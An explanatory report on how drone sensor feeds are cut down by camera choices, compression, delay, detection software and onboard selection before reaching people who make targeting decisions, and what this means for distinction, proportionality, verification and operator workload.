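# Filtering and displaying drone sensor feeds for human targeting decisions

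## Who watches a drone's feed, and what must a targeting decision rest on?

Military drones are uncrewed aircraft that people fly remotely, mostly for surveillance. Each carries cameras and other sensors and sends a stream of images and data, called its feed, to crews, analysts and commanders on the ground. They use the feed to find and follow people and vehicles, and sometimes to decide whether to attack them. The United States began firing missiles from drones in Afghanistan in 2001. Many other armed forces have since adopted drones to strike directly or to find targets for artillery, helicopters and other aircraft.

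Hardly anyone who decides on an attack works from the whole feed. A camera operator has already chosen where to point and how far to zoom in. An analyst may have summarized ten minutes of video in a line of text, or software may have drawn a box around a shape that resembles a truck. These are all examples of filtering, which is any step, by software or by a person, that selects, reduces, alters or ranks sensor data before the decision-maker sees it. Much of it helps, because a commander in a firefight cannot watch hours of video. But someone who receives only the filtered version cannot easily tell what was left out, which may include a detail that should have stopped the attack.

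### What the sensors record

The MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone, carries a fairly typical set of sensors. The U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper* (2026) lists a daylight television camera, infrared cameras in two wavebands, a camera that amplifies faint light, and a laser for measuring range and marking targets. Continuous video from the daylight or infrared camera is called full-motion video, and it is what most people mean by a drone's feed.

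Daylight video gives colour and fine detail. Infrared video shows heat, because every object gives off radiation, and hotter objects give off more and look brighter (Cummings, Marquez and Visser, 2007, *Shadow TUAV Single Operator Consolidation*). A project manager at the Ukrainian drone maker TAF Industries told RBC-Ukraine that operators can study the landscape closely by day, though nets and terrain easily hide vehicles. At night most of the detail is lost, but a running engine or a group of infantry stands out sharply against cold ground.

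Radar builds an image from the echoes of radio waves it sends out. It works through cloud and darkness, but the image looks little like a photograph and takes training to read. Signals data consists of radio and telephone traffic, often with an estimate of where it came from. The Predator, the Reaper's smaller predecessor, could carry a device that intercepted and located mobile phones, according to *Under Afghan Skies (2)*, an essay by the geographer Derek Gregory on Geographical Imaginations. An intercept may reveal that somebody in the area is planning an attack, but it does not show that this person is the man in the picture.

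### From the camera to the commander

Suppose that a Reaper's infrared camera shows a man climbing out of a truck with something long and narrow in his hand.

The sensor operator, who aims the cameras, sets the zoom and switches between infrared and daylight, is usually the first to notice something on the feed. The operator sits beside the pilot in a ground control station, which for US crews is normally in the continental United States. The pilot flies the aircraft, commands the mission and speaks on the radio. Clausen's *Flying the RPA mission* describes a third crew member, the mission intelligence coordinator, who keeps the other two informed about weather, threats and weapons. According to the U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper Fact Sheet*, a coordinator joins the basic crew only "when required".

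Screeners are imagery analysts who watch the same video as the crew at the same time, often thousands of kilometres from both the crew and the aircraft. In the US Air Force, they belong to a worldwide network of analysis sites. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Distributed Common Ground System* (2025) describes teams at these sites that work on several kinds of intelligence, with some sites specialising in signals. Clausen, an Air Force writer, claims that the imagery analysts can tell a woman holding a child from a man holding a gun on zoomed-in images, though this presumably refers to good images.

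When US forces in Afghanistan in 2010 used drones to watch people on the ground, a screener who thought a long object was a rifle reported it to the soldiers nearby through three other people. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)* reconstructs this arrangement from a military investigation. Screeners typed their observations into a chat room, and the coordinator read them aloud to the crew. The pilot then decided how to word them and radioed them to the joint terminal attack controller, a specialist who works with the ground force and acts as a "communications bridge", in the phrase of the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths*. The controller told the commander. By then four people had relayed the observation, and each could have added a "possible" or left one out.

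US doctrine separates the decision to attack from the permission to fire. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Close Air Support* (2014), an edition since revised, the ground commander has the final say over supporting fire in the area, while the controller directs the attacking aircraft and clears it to release weapons. The controller need not see the target, since one of the three types of control is for attacks in which the controller cannot see the aircraft at release or cannot see the target.

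The U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9—Operations Procedures* (2023) requires the crew of an attacking Reaper to make its own positive identification of the target before releasing a weapon. Positive identification means being as certain as the force's own rules require that an object or person is a lawful target. In combat, those rules vary by theatre. For training flights, the manual accepts either visual identification or confirmation of the target's location by other means, such as radar, map plots, data links or spoken directions from a controller. A crew that correctly confirms the location by these other means can still be wrong about who is there.

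The ground commander may never see the video. Air & Space Forces Magazine's history of ROVER, the receiver that brought drone video to troops in the field, recounts that at first only liaison staff in distant command centres could watch Predator imagery. An early portable model weighed nearly 50 pounds, and later ones were lighter, but troops do not always take one. In the operation that ended in the Uruzgan strike of February 2010, when US helicopters killed up to 23 Afghan civilians, neither the ground commander nor his controller had a receiver or access to the chat rooms. Geographical Imaginations reports that the commander had judged a receiver impractical for a mission on light all-terrain vehicles and relied on analysts with large screens elsewhere. A senior officer told investigators that a man in that position "has to trust what he is being told because he cannot see the convoy".

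Higher headquarters often have the reverse problem of seeing the feed without making the decision. Several special forces command posts in Afghanistan could follow that same Predator feed, and military lawyers were available to them. Yet Geographical Imaginations' *Angry Eyes 2* (2015) finds that staff in different places had different mixtures of video, chat and radio, and disagreed about what they were seeing. Who decides can also depend on the reason for the attack. A ground commander could order a strike against an imminent threat to his troops, but killing a named person on a target list required further clearance through the regional air operations centre.

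### Shorter chains

Smaller drones need fewer people. The US Army's Shadow had a crew of two, one to fly it and one to run the camera. Cummings and colleagues studied how one operator might do both jobs. Looking for targets took the camera operator's full attention, so they proposed handing part of that work to automated target recognition, software that detects objects in sensor data and classifies them as, for example, vehicles or people.

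Front-line reconnaissance in Ukraine, as the TAF manager describes it, differs greatly from the American chain. Crews fly over the same sector for months and come to know it well. Their main task on each flight is to compare the ground with how it looked last time and spot fresh vehicle tracks or a newly dug trench. Analysts at the command post receive the same stream and can catch what a tired operator misses by reviewing the video and comparing it with other intelligence. Software highlights shapes that resemble vehicles or camouflaged positions, and servers pool video from many drones so algorithms can look for patterns such as column movements.

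He speaks for a manufacturer and may well be describing the arrangement at its best. But it differs importantly from the radio relay because people at the command post can check the crew's account against the picture itself. The picture is still filtered, since the operator chooses where to look and the software determines what is highlighted.

Some developers want software to make the first selection from a drone's feed, before even the sensor operator sees it. Smart Sensor, an AI system meant to let a drone carry out surveillance and pass on targeting data by itself, would do this on board the aircraft. In 2021 and 2022 the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Lab tried out interface designs for the system. The lab's staff consulted pilots, sensor operators, coordinators, screeners and their supervisors, and concluded that people in different roles needed different layouts and different access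 to information.

### Approving an attack and supervising one

Software can find, label and rank targets while people still decide whether to attack. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, gives the example of a weapon that uses machine learning to detect a target and identify its type, then presents the result to an operator who decides whether to engage. She does not consider such a weapon autonomous in itself. Requiring human approval before a weapon fires is often called having a human "in the loop".

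Under human supervision, also called having a human "on the loop", the system can select and attack targets within limits that people set beforehand, while an operator watches and can stop it. The display must let the operator follow what the system is doing and override it, including when events on the ground have made the plan out of date.

Whether a person must approve each attack or only supervises affects what happens when filtering software misses something. If approval is required and the software fails to flag a target, there is normally no attack. But if the operator is only supervising and the software fails to flag a family next to the target, the attack goes ahead because the operator has seen no reason to step in. Requiring approval is not a complete safeguard either, since a person can approve a well-presented mistake. Meaningful human control, a term that the advocacy organisation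 Article 36 brought into the debate, therefore requires people to have enough understanding, time and power to govern each use of force, and an "approve" button provides only some of the power.

### What the law requires the decider to know

The law of armed conflict places three duties on an attacker that are relevant to the feed. Distinction requires directing attacks only at fighters, military objects, and civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The duty of verification is in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is neither civilian nor specially protected. An attacker must call off the attack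 if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Under the same treaty, a person counts as a civilian in case of doubt.

Russia, China and Ukraine are parties to the protocol, but the United States, India, Israel, Pakistan, Iran and Turkey are not. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that customary law binds every state to the same basic duties, whether or not it has joined the protocol. The United States accepts distinction and proportionality as binding and requires its forces to take feasible precautions.

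In practice each duty comes down to questions of fact.

| Duty | What the decider needs to know |
|---|---|
| Distinction | Who is present; what they are doing; what innocent explanation would fit the same behaviour |
| Proportionality | Who is nearby, including people inside buildings or outside the frame; what the weapon would do at that spot; what the attack would achieve |
| Verification | Where each piece of information came from; how old it is; how sure the observer was and whether anyone disagreed; what further check there is time for |

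Some of these facts are harder to establish from the air than others. A camera may show a rifle, but AK-47s were commonplace in Afghanistan, as Geographical Imaginations points out, so having one was weak evidence that someone was a fighter. A person's age is easy to overlook. A count of a truck's passengers is no longer reliable once the truck stops out of the camera's view.

The meaning of "feasible" is open to argument. States generally take it to mean what is practicable in the circumstances at the time, including military ones, so nobody has to wait for certainty. But the duty rests on the person who decides, whether or not that person can see the video. A commander who can't see it can meet the duty only by asking those who can what they actually saw, how long ago, and whether any of them disagrees.

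### What it means to be informed

The person making a targeting decision needs to have the facts in mind, not just somewhere in the system. Mica Endsley, an engineer who later became chief scientist of the US Air Force, set out a psychological theory in 1995 that can describe what this person needs to understand. It divides situation awareness into three levels, which are perception of what is present, comprehension of what it means, and projection of what will happen next.

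For the man with the long object, perception means seeing a warm human figure, a narrow shape in his hand, a truck and its heading. Comprehension means judging whether the shape is a rifle or a shovel, and whether the truck is approaching friendly troops or driving away from them. Projection means predicting where the truck will be in ten minutes, whether it will threaten anyone then, and who else will be near it when a missile arrives.

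A display can help at the third level as well as the first. Shadow operators had to work out in their heads, from fuel and airspeed, how far the aircraft could still fly, so Cummings and colleagues proposed a map that greyed out the areas beyond its reach. Relayed messages tend to be less helpful because they convey comprehension without the perception behind it. A commander who hears "man with a rifle" cannot go back to the blurred heat signature on the screen and consider whether the man is holding a shovel.

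The official findings on Uruzgan closely resemble Endsley's list. *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (U.S. Forces Afghanistan, 2010) reports that the commander lacked a clear understanding of who was in the vehicles, where they were, which way they were going and what they were likely to do.

A targeting decision is informed if the person responsible, when deciding, understands the facts that distinction, proportionality and verification depend on. That understanding must be accurate and current at all three levels of situation awareness, and the person must also know how certain each fact is and what nobody has been able to see. Watching the video is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. A commander with a careful radio summary may be better informed than an officer in front of a large screen who has missed the chat messages. Being informed also does not guarantee a good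 decision. Endsley kept situation awareness separate from decision-making because people can understand a situation well and still choose badly, or understand it poorly and choose well by luck.

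## What is lost between the sensor and the screen?

People and software change a drone camera's picture several times before it reaches the person deciding on an attack, usually because the radio link is too slow, the image shakes, or there are too many objects to check. Some of these changes destroy information, while others only hide it, so that anyone with the original recording and enough time can recover it.

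A filtering step is reversible if people can recover what went into it. For a targeting decision, they have to recover it before the crew releases a weapon. Footage that investigators copy from the aircraft the next day may explain a mistaken strike, but it is too late to prevent it.

The main steps usually come in the order below, but systems differ, and a drone's onboard computer may do some of them before transmission.

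| Step | Purpose | What goes missing | Is the loss reversible? | Can the viewer tell? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing and zoom | Show one place in detail | Everything outside the frame; fine detail when zoomed out | No, the camera can only look again later | The frame has edges, but gives no hint of what lies beyond them |
| Daylight or infrared | Suit the light | Colour and markings in infrared; heat in daylight | Only if the aircraft records both | Yes, on the video itself |
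| Frame rate and resolution | Fit the link | Brief movements; small objects | Only from a fuller recording | Jerky motion is obvious, a missing small object is not |
| Stabilisation and enhancement | Steady and clarify the image | Original brightness, shadows, frame edges | Yes, if someone keeps the original | Rarely |
| Compression and transmission | Fit the link | Faint texture and fine detail; some seconds or fractions of a second | Not from the received video | Blocky patches are obvious, mild smoothing and steady delay are not |
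| Detection, tracking and classification | Direct attention | Unmarked objects; differences within a class | Yes, while the video is available | The marks are visible, the misses are not |
| Merging with other sensors | Give one combined picture | Disagreements and differences in age | Yes, if the inputs remain available | Only with labels |
| Ranking | Put urgent items first | Low-ranked items, in practice | Yes, by opening the full list | Only if the display counts what it leaves out |
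| Thumbnail, symbol or text | Fit a map or a message | Movement, surroundings, doubt | Only by going back to the video | It is plainly a summary, but of unknown completeness |

### Zoom and field of view

An ordinary drone camera covers only the spot where the sensor operator points it, a "soda straw" area the size of a building or two (SatNews, 2011). It records nothing outside that area, so a family standing one street away would not appear in the footage, and no later step could add them.

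Zooming out brings the family into the frame but makes them smaller. Suppose the picture is 1,920 pixels wide, as in standard high-definition video, and covers 100 metres of ground. Each pixel then spans about 5 cm, so an adult 1.7 m tall takes up about 33 pixels and a child of 1.1 m about 21, a difference a careful viewer might well notice. If the same picture covers 1,000 metres, each pixel spans about 52 cm, and the adult is roughly 3 pixels tall and the child 2. Blur or a shadow can easily account for one pixel, so the difference nearly vanishes.

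These figures are for people seen at full height. A drone's camera points down, so standing people appear shorter. From an angle of 45 degrees, the adult in the close view is about 23 pixels tall and the child about 15. From straight overhead, only heads and shoulders are visible, and the image does not show height.

Flying lower does not solve the problem either. People look larger from a lower aircraft but spend less time on the screen, as Guo, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Determining Human Perceptual Envelope in Fixed Wing UAV Surveillance*.

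### Cameras that cover a whole town

Wide-area cameras avoid part of this trade-off by recording a very large picture at once. The best known is Gorgon Stare, a US Air Force system for the Reaper, which began with nine cameras. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a version with 368 cameras and 1.8 billion pixels per frame, covering 10 by 10 km at 15 cm per pixel. Spread evenly over that area, each pixel would cover a square about 24 cm wide, so the 15 cm figure presumably applies to the sharpest part of the picture. Even there, an adult at full length spans only about 11 pixels and a child 7.

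No ordinary radio link can carry all this data. The ACLU's *Report Details Government's Ability to Analyze Massive Aerial Surveillance Video Streams* gives a figure of several terabytes a minute for ARGUS-IS, the imaging system behind the larger version. Three terabytes a minute is 400 gigabits a second, or 80,000 times the capacity of a 5-megabit-per-second link. The aircraft therefore sends small views cut from the full image. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the first pods could send 10 views at once and the next set 30, compared with one from the Reaper's normal camera. The views also have a lower frame rate than full-motion video.

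The rest of the picture can stay in storage. A Navy SBIR account of a related Logos Technologies sensor describes an on-board processor that holds six or more hours of mission data, so analysts can go back and trace where a vehicle came from. They can also recover what the selected windows left out, but only if they already suspect that a particular street at a particular time is worth looking at.

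### How much detail is enough?

In 1958, the night-vision researcher John Johnson measured how much detail people needed to make out military targets through a viewing device. *Resolution requirements and the Johnson criteria revisited* (Leachtenauer, 2003) describes his method. Johnson moved a target away until observers could barely identify it, then found the finest pattern of bars they could still make out at that distance. Detail is measured in cycles. A cycle is one dark bar plus one light bar and needs at least two pixels.

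For a 50% chance of success, observers needed about 1 cycle across the target's smallest dimension to detect that something of military interest was there. They needed 4 to recognise its class, such as tank or truck, and 6.4 to identify the model. Sjaardema, Smith and Birch (2015), in *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria*, give the formula that later researchers added for other levels of detail:

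P = x^E / (1 + x^E), where x = N / N50 and E = 2.7 + 0.7x

P is the probability of success, given enough time. N is the number of cycles on the target, and N50 is the number that gives a 50% chance. Doubling the cycles from N50 raises the chance to about 95%, and halving them lowers it to about 11%.

A person is about 50 cm wide. In the 100-metre view, a person spans around 10 pixels, or 5 cycles at most, which is plenty for detection. In the 1,000-metre view, a person spans half a cycle, and the formula gives an 11% chance of detecting someone who stands still. A standard correction for moving targets cuts the required cycles by a third, which raises the chance to about 28%. These figures are rough because Johnson's criteria are based mostly on vehicles.

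These models also have serious faults. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs, in *New metric for predicting target acquisition performance*, call them "fundamentally flawed" because they depend on the finest detail an imager can resolve and ignore how clearly it reproduces coarser detail. Sjaardema and colleagues add that such models rarely allow for differences between observers.

Leachtenauer's objection matters most for the man with the long object. In one experiment, observers needed anywhere from 3 to 44 lines across an aircraft to identify it, depending on the type. Identification depended on resolving the feature that distinguished the aircraft from similar ones, which took one or two lines across that feature. The blade of a shovel is perhaps 20 cm wide, so it covers about four pixels in the close view and less than half of one in the wide view. In the wide view, a viewer might still see that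 a person is there but could not tell a shovel from a rifle.

Imagery analysts have a more practical measure, the National Imagery Interpretability Rating Scale, which runs from 0 (unusable) to 9. Each level lists things an analyst should be able to make out. The Federation of American Scientists' *National Image Interpretability Rating Scales* gives the lists along with ground-resolved distance, the width of one cycle on the ground. In the infrared list, an analyst should be able to identify a person's arms and legs at level 8 (10 to 20 cm), and shovels or rakes in the back of an open truck at level 9 (below 10 cm).

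With 5 cm pixels, the 100-metre view has a ground-resolved distance of 10 cm at best, on the border between these two levels. The 1,000-metre view has a ground-resolved distance of about a metre, which is level 5. The infrared list for that level includes identifying an outdoor tennis court. If someone watching a level 5 picture reports a rifle, the commander has good reason to ask how they identified it.

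### What infrared leaves out

Infrared imagery doesn't show the paint, lettering and clothing colours that help observers tell one thing from another. Sjaardema and colleagues describe a 2003 test on tanks in which observers needed 7.5 cycles for 50% success with visible light and 11.5 with infrared. The experimenter suspected that missing details such as paint colour explained the gap. In a comparison of small boats, however, observers needed fewer cycles with infrared than with greyscale daylight video.

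Infrared also depends on a difference in temperature. One US model estimates the cycles needed for a 50% chance of detection in a moderately cluttered scene as 6/ΔT² + 0.75, where ΔT is the thermal contrast in degrees. A contrast of 3 degrees requires 1.4 cycles, while a contrast of 1 degree requires 6.75, almost five times as much detail. A truck with a running engine may therefore be clearly visible while people standing on warm ground beside it hardly show. Window glass blocks most thermal infrared, so passengers can be invisible even when their car is not. The viewer can easily tell that the picture is infrared, but not whether someone is present on a patch of ground that looks empty.

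### Fewer frames and clearer frames

The capacity of an air-to-ground link can change sharply in a short time. *H.264 Format/Bitrate/Quality Tradeoff Study* (Kopansky, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2010) describes the choice between resolution, frame rate and picture quality when the link cannot carry all three.

*Perceptual Study of the Impact of Varying Frame Rate on Motion Imagery* (Fenimore, Irvine and colleagues, 2006) tested how frame rate affected nine viewers' ability to detect or identify a faint moving "bug" in 288 ten-second synthetic clips. The viewers did significantly worse below 10 frames a second. Similar-looking objects also made the bug harder to detect, except when contrast was high. Using synthetic clips let the experimenters control contrast and speed exactly, but it leaves some doubt about where the limit lies in real footage.

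Still images can be better than video for finding targets, but they are a poor way to judge behaviour. Skirlo, Matthews and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of relative effectiveness of video with serial visual presentation*, showed people aerial views of military targets in forest, either as video or as a series of still images that changed at an equivalent rate. The viewers found a larger share of the targets in the stills, probably because each part of the scene stayed in place long enough to inspect. But someone swinging an axe and someone aiming a rifle can look alike in a single frame, and it may take the next second of movement to tell them apart.

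Stabilisation shifts and crops each frame to cancel the aircraft's movement, and contrast enhancement spreads the brightness values so faint shapes stand out. Neither adds detail that the camera did not record. Sjaardema and colleagues report a 2008 study in which contrast enhancement did not significantly improve recognition. The experimenters thought the critical features were too small to resolve at any contrast. The scenes were also fairly uncluttered, and in busier ones enhancement would have made the clutter stand out too.

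Inside Unmanned Systems' *Software Evolves to Improve ISR Data Management* describes software from Cubic that lets users remove shadows beside buildings and "turn the clouds on and off". A daylight camera cannot record what is behind a thick cloud, so any ground shown there must come from earlier frames, another sensor or an estimate. A viewer may mistake it for live video. Cubic says the software keeps the raw data, so anyone who knows that a filter is on can check the original.

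### Compression and delay

Uncompressed colour video at 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, 24 bits per pixel and 30 frames a second takes about 1.5 gigabits a second, so sending it over a 5-megabit-per-second link requires roughly 300-fold compression.

Much of this reduction loses little information, because one frame usually resembles the next. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Using the h.264 standard might not be the best idea* explains that the common H.264 format sends a full picture only occasionally and builds the frames in between from their differences. Spacing the full pictures further apart saves more data, but a transmission error can then spoil every frame until the next full picture arrives. The encoder saves still more by rounding off fine and faint detail, which the receiver cannot recover.

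The clearest measurements of how video compression affects operators are old. In *Video Bandwidth Reduction/Compression Research for the Army Remotely Piloted Vehicle System*, Agin, Hershberger and Lukosevicius (1980) had operators look for tanks, trucks and other vehicles in simulated drone video. Threefold compression did not appreciably reduce performance. Stronger compression made single vehicles harder to find but did not affect detection of groups of ten. In an experiment for the same Army programme, *Effects of Video Bandwidth Compression Processing on Operator Performance*, recognition worsened at 7.5-fold compression and detection only at 15-fold.

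The ratios do not carry over to modern video, because the 1980 system had about 256 by 262 picture elements and did not exploit the similarity between frames as H.264 does. But the order in which performance failed matters, because over some range operators could still find a vehicle but had become worse at identifying it. A lone figure near a target is also closer to the single vehicle than to the group of ten.

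Engineers can also tune compression for software instead of human viewers. *Towards Live Video Analytics with On-Drone Deeper-yet-Compatible Compression* (2021) tests a method that keeps what a detection program needs and compresses the rest harder. In tests above a highway, the method achieved compression gains of 925% to 1,351%, depending on the drone's altitude. Video like this might be good enough for counting cars but lack the background a person would use to judge what the cars were doing.

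Viewers can miss a delay completely unless the video shows a clock, because delay doesn't blur the picture. A hop through a geostationary satellite takes about a quarter of a second, and encoding and relays add to that. In Inside Unmanned Systems, a manager at the encoder maker Haivision says that more than a second "can be way too long" and that his company's encoder needs only 50 milliseconds. A car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres in a second. The viewer can still recognise the car in a late picture, but the car and the people who were about to cross the road are no longer where the picture shows them.

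The same 1980 research measured how low frame rates affect steering a camera. Operators could search an area with about two new frames a second, but they needed about 4 to 7.5 to centre a target with conventional controls. Controls that compensated for the image's movement made centring workable even at the slowest rate, 0.12 frames a second, which left more than eight seconds between frames. The experiment varied the gap between frames rather than the transmission delay, so it is only indirect evidence about satellite lag.

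Haivision's software also saves bandwidth by attaching data such as position and speed to only some of the frames, so the picture on the screen may be newer than the coordinates beside it.

### From picture to symbol

Detection software turns the picture into a list of detected objects. Nguyen and colleagues report that two widely used older detectors lost 30% and 50% of their accuracy when researchers moved them from ground-level photographs to aerial images. In one of the aerial collections, most people were 2 to 32 pixels in size. Retraining on aerial images helps, but it cannot recover differences that the pixels did not record.

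A detector can also work well for its intended purpose and still leave out information that a targeting decision needs. Engineers at the US Army Research Laboratory wrote software that finds moving people so that small drones can avoid colliding with them. Marathe, Files and colleagues (2017) observe in *Heterogeneous Systems for Information-Variable Environments (HIVE)* that, for this purpose, it hardly matters whether a clump contains three people or five. In one clip of people in woods, the software detected 64 of 127 annotated figures. The team also suggested using the method to pick out interesting stretches of surveillance footage for analysts. Someone weighing proportionality would need to know that the method was not designed to count people.

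Classification gives everything in a class the same label, so "person" covers both a soldier and a small child. Tracking uses predictions to fill gaps in what the sensor sees. Knogin's *military video analytics*, a vendor's product page, describes a tracker that keeps following an object behind buildings or trees by extrapolating its motion. While the object is hidden, the mark on the screen shows its predicted position. If a tracked car goes behind a building and a different car comes out, the software may give the second car the first one's label.

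Standard data formats could make some of this filtering visible. ST 0903, a format for sending detections along with video, has separate fields for how many objects the software detected in a frame and how many it reported, as ImpleoTV's *Supported MISB 903 (VMTI) tags* shows. If the software detected 40 objects and reported 12, a designer could choose to have the display show that 28 were left out.

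Merging sensor data can hide disagreement between detectors. If one detector gives a 90% chance that an object is a person and another gives 10%, their average is 50%, the same as for two detectors that are both unsure. A viewer would want to look into the first case, because something about the object has misled one of the detectors. Merging can also combine images taken at different times. Cubic's software places live video over a still image of the surrounding area, which gives useful context, but the still may be from the day before.

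Display software can then rank or hide whatever data remains. Software from the Canadian company CarteNav lets an operator who is looking for moving ships remove all the stationary ones from the display. The operator can easily reverse this if they remember the setting is on. Until they do, the display won't show a fishing boat drifting beside the suspect ship. A confidence threshold for alerts hides objects in much the same way.

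The final reduction can remove almost all of the data. An alert in Knogin's product consists of a position, a class, a confidence score and one video frame. The ImpleoTV player shows a detection that has only a centre point as a cross on the map. Ten seconds of video at 5 megabits a second is about 6 megabytes, while the message "two adult males by truck" is 24 characters. The message is quicker to read and easy to pass on by radio, but it does not show whether the observer watched the men for ten minutes or glanced at a single frame.

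### When the drone does the filtering

When these steps happen on the ground, someone can usually still review at least the video that arrived. If the drone does the processing, it selects what to send over the radio link, so people on the ground may receive only the results.

Filtering sensor feeds is clearly better than leaving footage unwatched or not collecting it. In *Overwatch Imaging's ASO Software Integrates AI with Sensors* (Burgess, 2026), Greg Davis, the founder of Overwatch Imaging, says the US Navy collects far more data than it can look at, and sometimes doesn't collect data at all because nobody could view it. His company puts a small computer between the sensor and the crew's workstation. The computer searches the images, sends alerts and can steer the sensor by itself.

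Marathe and colleagues planned an experiment on a more severe version of this problem. A robot or drone examines full-quality images with the limited software it can carry, then sends heavily compressed copies to a command post, where people and more powerful software examine them again. To test the human part, the researchers had 16 volunteers look for chairs in photographs shown at four a second, some of them compressed 2,000-fold, which shrinks a colour photograph of 512 by 662 pixels to about 500 bytes. The command post would thus be better equipped to judge the images but would have only the degraded copies. If its conclusion differed from the drone's, settling the matter would require the original image.

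If the drone neither sends nor stores the original sensor data, people cannot catch what its software misses. Suppose the software flags a truck and overlooks a child beside it. On an ordinary feed, the sensor operator, a screener or an analyst at a command post might still notice the child. With on-board selection, they receive a thumbnail of the truck and nothing about the child. Investigators cannot find the error afterwards, and engineers cannot work out how often such errors happen, because they have no record of what was there.

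Storing everything on the aircraft solves only part of this. If the software also steers the camera, the recording shows only where the software pointed the camera. A crew that has to decide immediately also needs the original frames sent over the same narrow link. At 5 megabits a second, one uncompressed high-definition frame takes about ten seconds to arrive. A patch of 200 by 200 pixels around the truck takes a fifth of a second, but a person or software has to choose the patch.

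## How much video can one person watch, and when does filtering help?

People miss things on unfiltered video too, and they miss more the longer they watch. Around 2014, Breaking Defense's *Teaching Drones How To See* described the US military's usual method as having young service members stare at live or archived footage "until their eyes glaze over". The Navy was then buying Kestrel, software that highlights possible boats for operators of the Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter. A Navy official said it reduced workload, improved detection and let crews search a larger area in the same time, but he was talking about a recent purchase and cited no trials.

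Army officials made a related argument after the Uruzgan strike, blaming information overload, according to *GiCoMAF* (Zak, Parmet and Oron-Gilad, 2020). In their view, the drone's operators had evidence of children in the trucks but gave it too little attention among everything else they were handling. If so, showing the operators less might have helped, provided that the evidence of children wasn't filtered out.

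### Why people stop noticing

People detect fewer signals as a long watch goes on, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Interest in it began with radar operators in the Second World War, whose performance dropped during their shifts. Norman Mackworth had people watch a simulated radar display for rare signals, and their accuracy fell markedly within the first 30 minutes, according to *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control*. Later experimenters saw a decline after as little as five minutes in some tasks, as *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time* notes.

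*Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* cites a monotonous task in which detection fell by 15% in half an hour. An operator who began by noticing 90 of every 100 events would then notice about 76. Half of such a decline typically comes in the first 15 minutes, according to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*.

The decline is larger when signals are brief, when several things appear at once and when the task is complex. Rare signals and poor displays also worsen it, according to *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue*. Drone surveillance can combine all of these conditions. For example, a courtyard may stay empty for three hours before a child crosses it in four seconds.

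Psychologists disagree about the cause, and *Brain Connectivity Analysis Under Semantic Vigilance and Enhanced Mental States* sets out three theories. According to the overload theory, watching uses up mental resources faster than people can replenish them. In the underload theory, the cause is monotony, and in the motivational theory, it is a gradual withdrawal of effort. Software that takes over part of the search should help if overload is the main cause, but if the cause is underload, it could make the problem worse by leaving the operator with even less to do.

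Most of these experiments used simple signals, and a screener who discusses a compound with colleagues in a chat room may well stay alert for longer. Researchers have also tried rest breaks as a remedy. On a live mission, a break requires a second person who knows what has happened so far and can take over the screen.

### Adding feeds

The US Air Force wants single operators to control several drones at once. *Supervisory Presentation for Research, Information, Integration and Testing (SPRINT)* (Hughes, Rothwell and colleagues, 2015) calls for more research into what this would demand of them. Some of the most relevant evidence comes from *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016), which tested experienced military operators in a simulated control room.

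Ten operators tracked a vehicle through a town among five to nine similar vehicles. They kept it locked in view for an average of 31% of the time with one drone and 42% with two linked drones. Many set one camera to a wide view and the other to a close-up without being told to. Pairing the views this way offsets some of the loss from zooming in.

The same operators then had to use three drones to guard a building with several entrances, follow a suspicious vehicle and scan a shoreline. Each scenario lasted only four minutes and contained eight events, but seven of the ten operators gave up before the end.

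The researchers next gave single operators aids, such as a tool that automatically moved the camera through a list of points. They compared these operators with teams that had one person per drone and no aids. This time all the drones watched the same building, and the job was to report vehicles going in and out.

| Drones | Who watched | Missed exits | Missed entrances | Missed suspect vehicles | Duplicate reports | Time to settle into the task |
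|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Two operators | 2% | 3% | 0.5% | 15% | 10 min |
| 2 | One operator | 2% | 4% | 0.7% | 5% | 6 min |
| 2 | One operator with aids | 3% | 3% | 0.5% | 5% | 2 min |
| 3 | Three operators | 1% | 1% | 0% | 25% | 13 min |
| 3 | One operator with aids | 3% | 3% | 0.5% | 8% | 3.5 min |

One person could therefore handle three feeds of the same place reasonably well. With four feeds, single operators felt lost, and some ignored one of the drones. Teams of four also did badly, because they talked constantly and reported the same vehicles many times. Each group had only five to eight operators. A vehicle leaving a building is also much easier to spot than a child standing beside one.

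An experiment with ground robots suggests that giving an operator a second task can cause more misses than giving them more feeds. Three soldiers each watched the cameras of five robots moving slowly along a border fence. They missed 4% of obstacles and 3% of hazards on the fence, hardly more than two-person crews running a single robot (3% and 2%). When the same soldiers each had to drive one robot as well as watch its camera, they missed 6% and 5%. A drone operator who steers cameras, answers the radio and reads chat messages is closer to the soldiers who had to drive.

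### Estimating the limit

Fan-out is an estimate of how many drones one person can control. *FleetScape* (2026), which presents a mixed-reality display for drone fleets, describes it as a measure based on how long a drone is active and how long the operator spends interacting with it. A common version uses neglect time, which is how long a drone can go without attention before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time is how long the operator spends on it at each visit. While the first drone runs by itself, the operator can visit as many others as there are interaction times in the neglect time. Adding the first drone gives:

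drones per operator = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

With a neglect time of 60 seconds and an interaction time of 20 seconds, one operator can handle four drones. If careful checking doubles the interaction time to 40 seconds, the number falls to 2.5. An operator who takes on three drones anyway needs 120 seconds for each round, so each drone goes unattended for 80 seconds, 20 seconds longer than the neglect time. The easiest way to keep up is to go back to 20-second checks.

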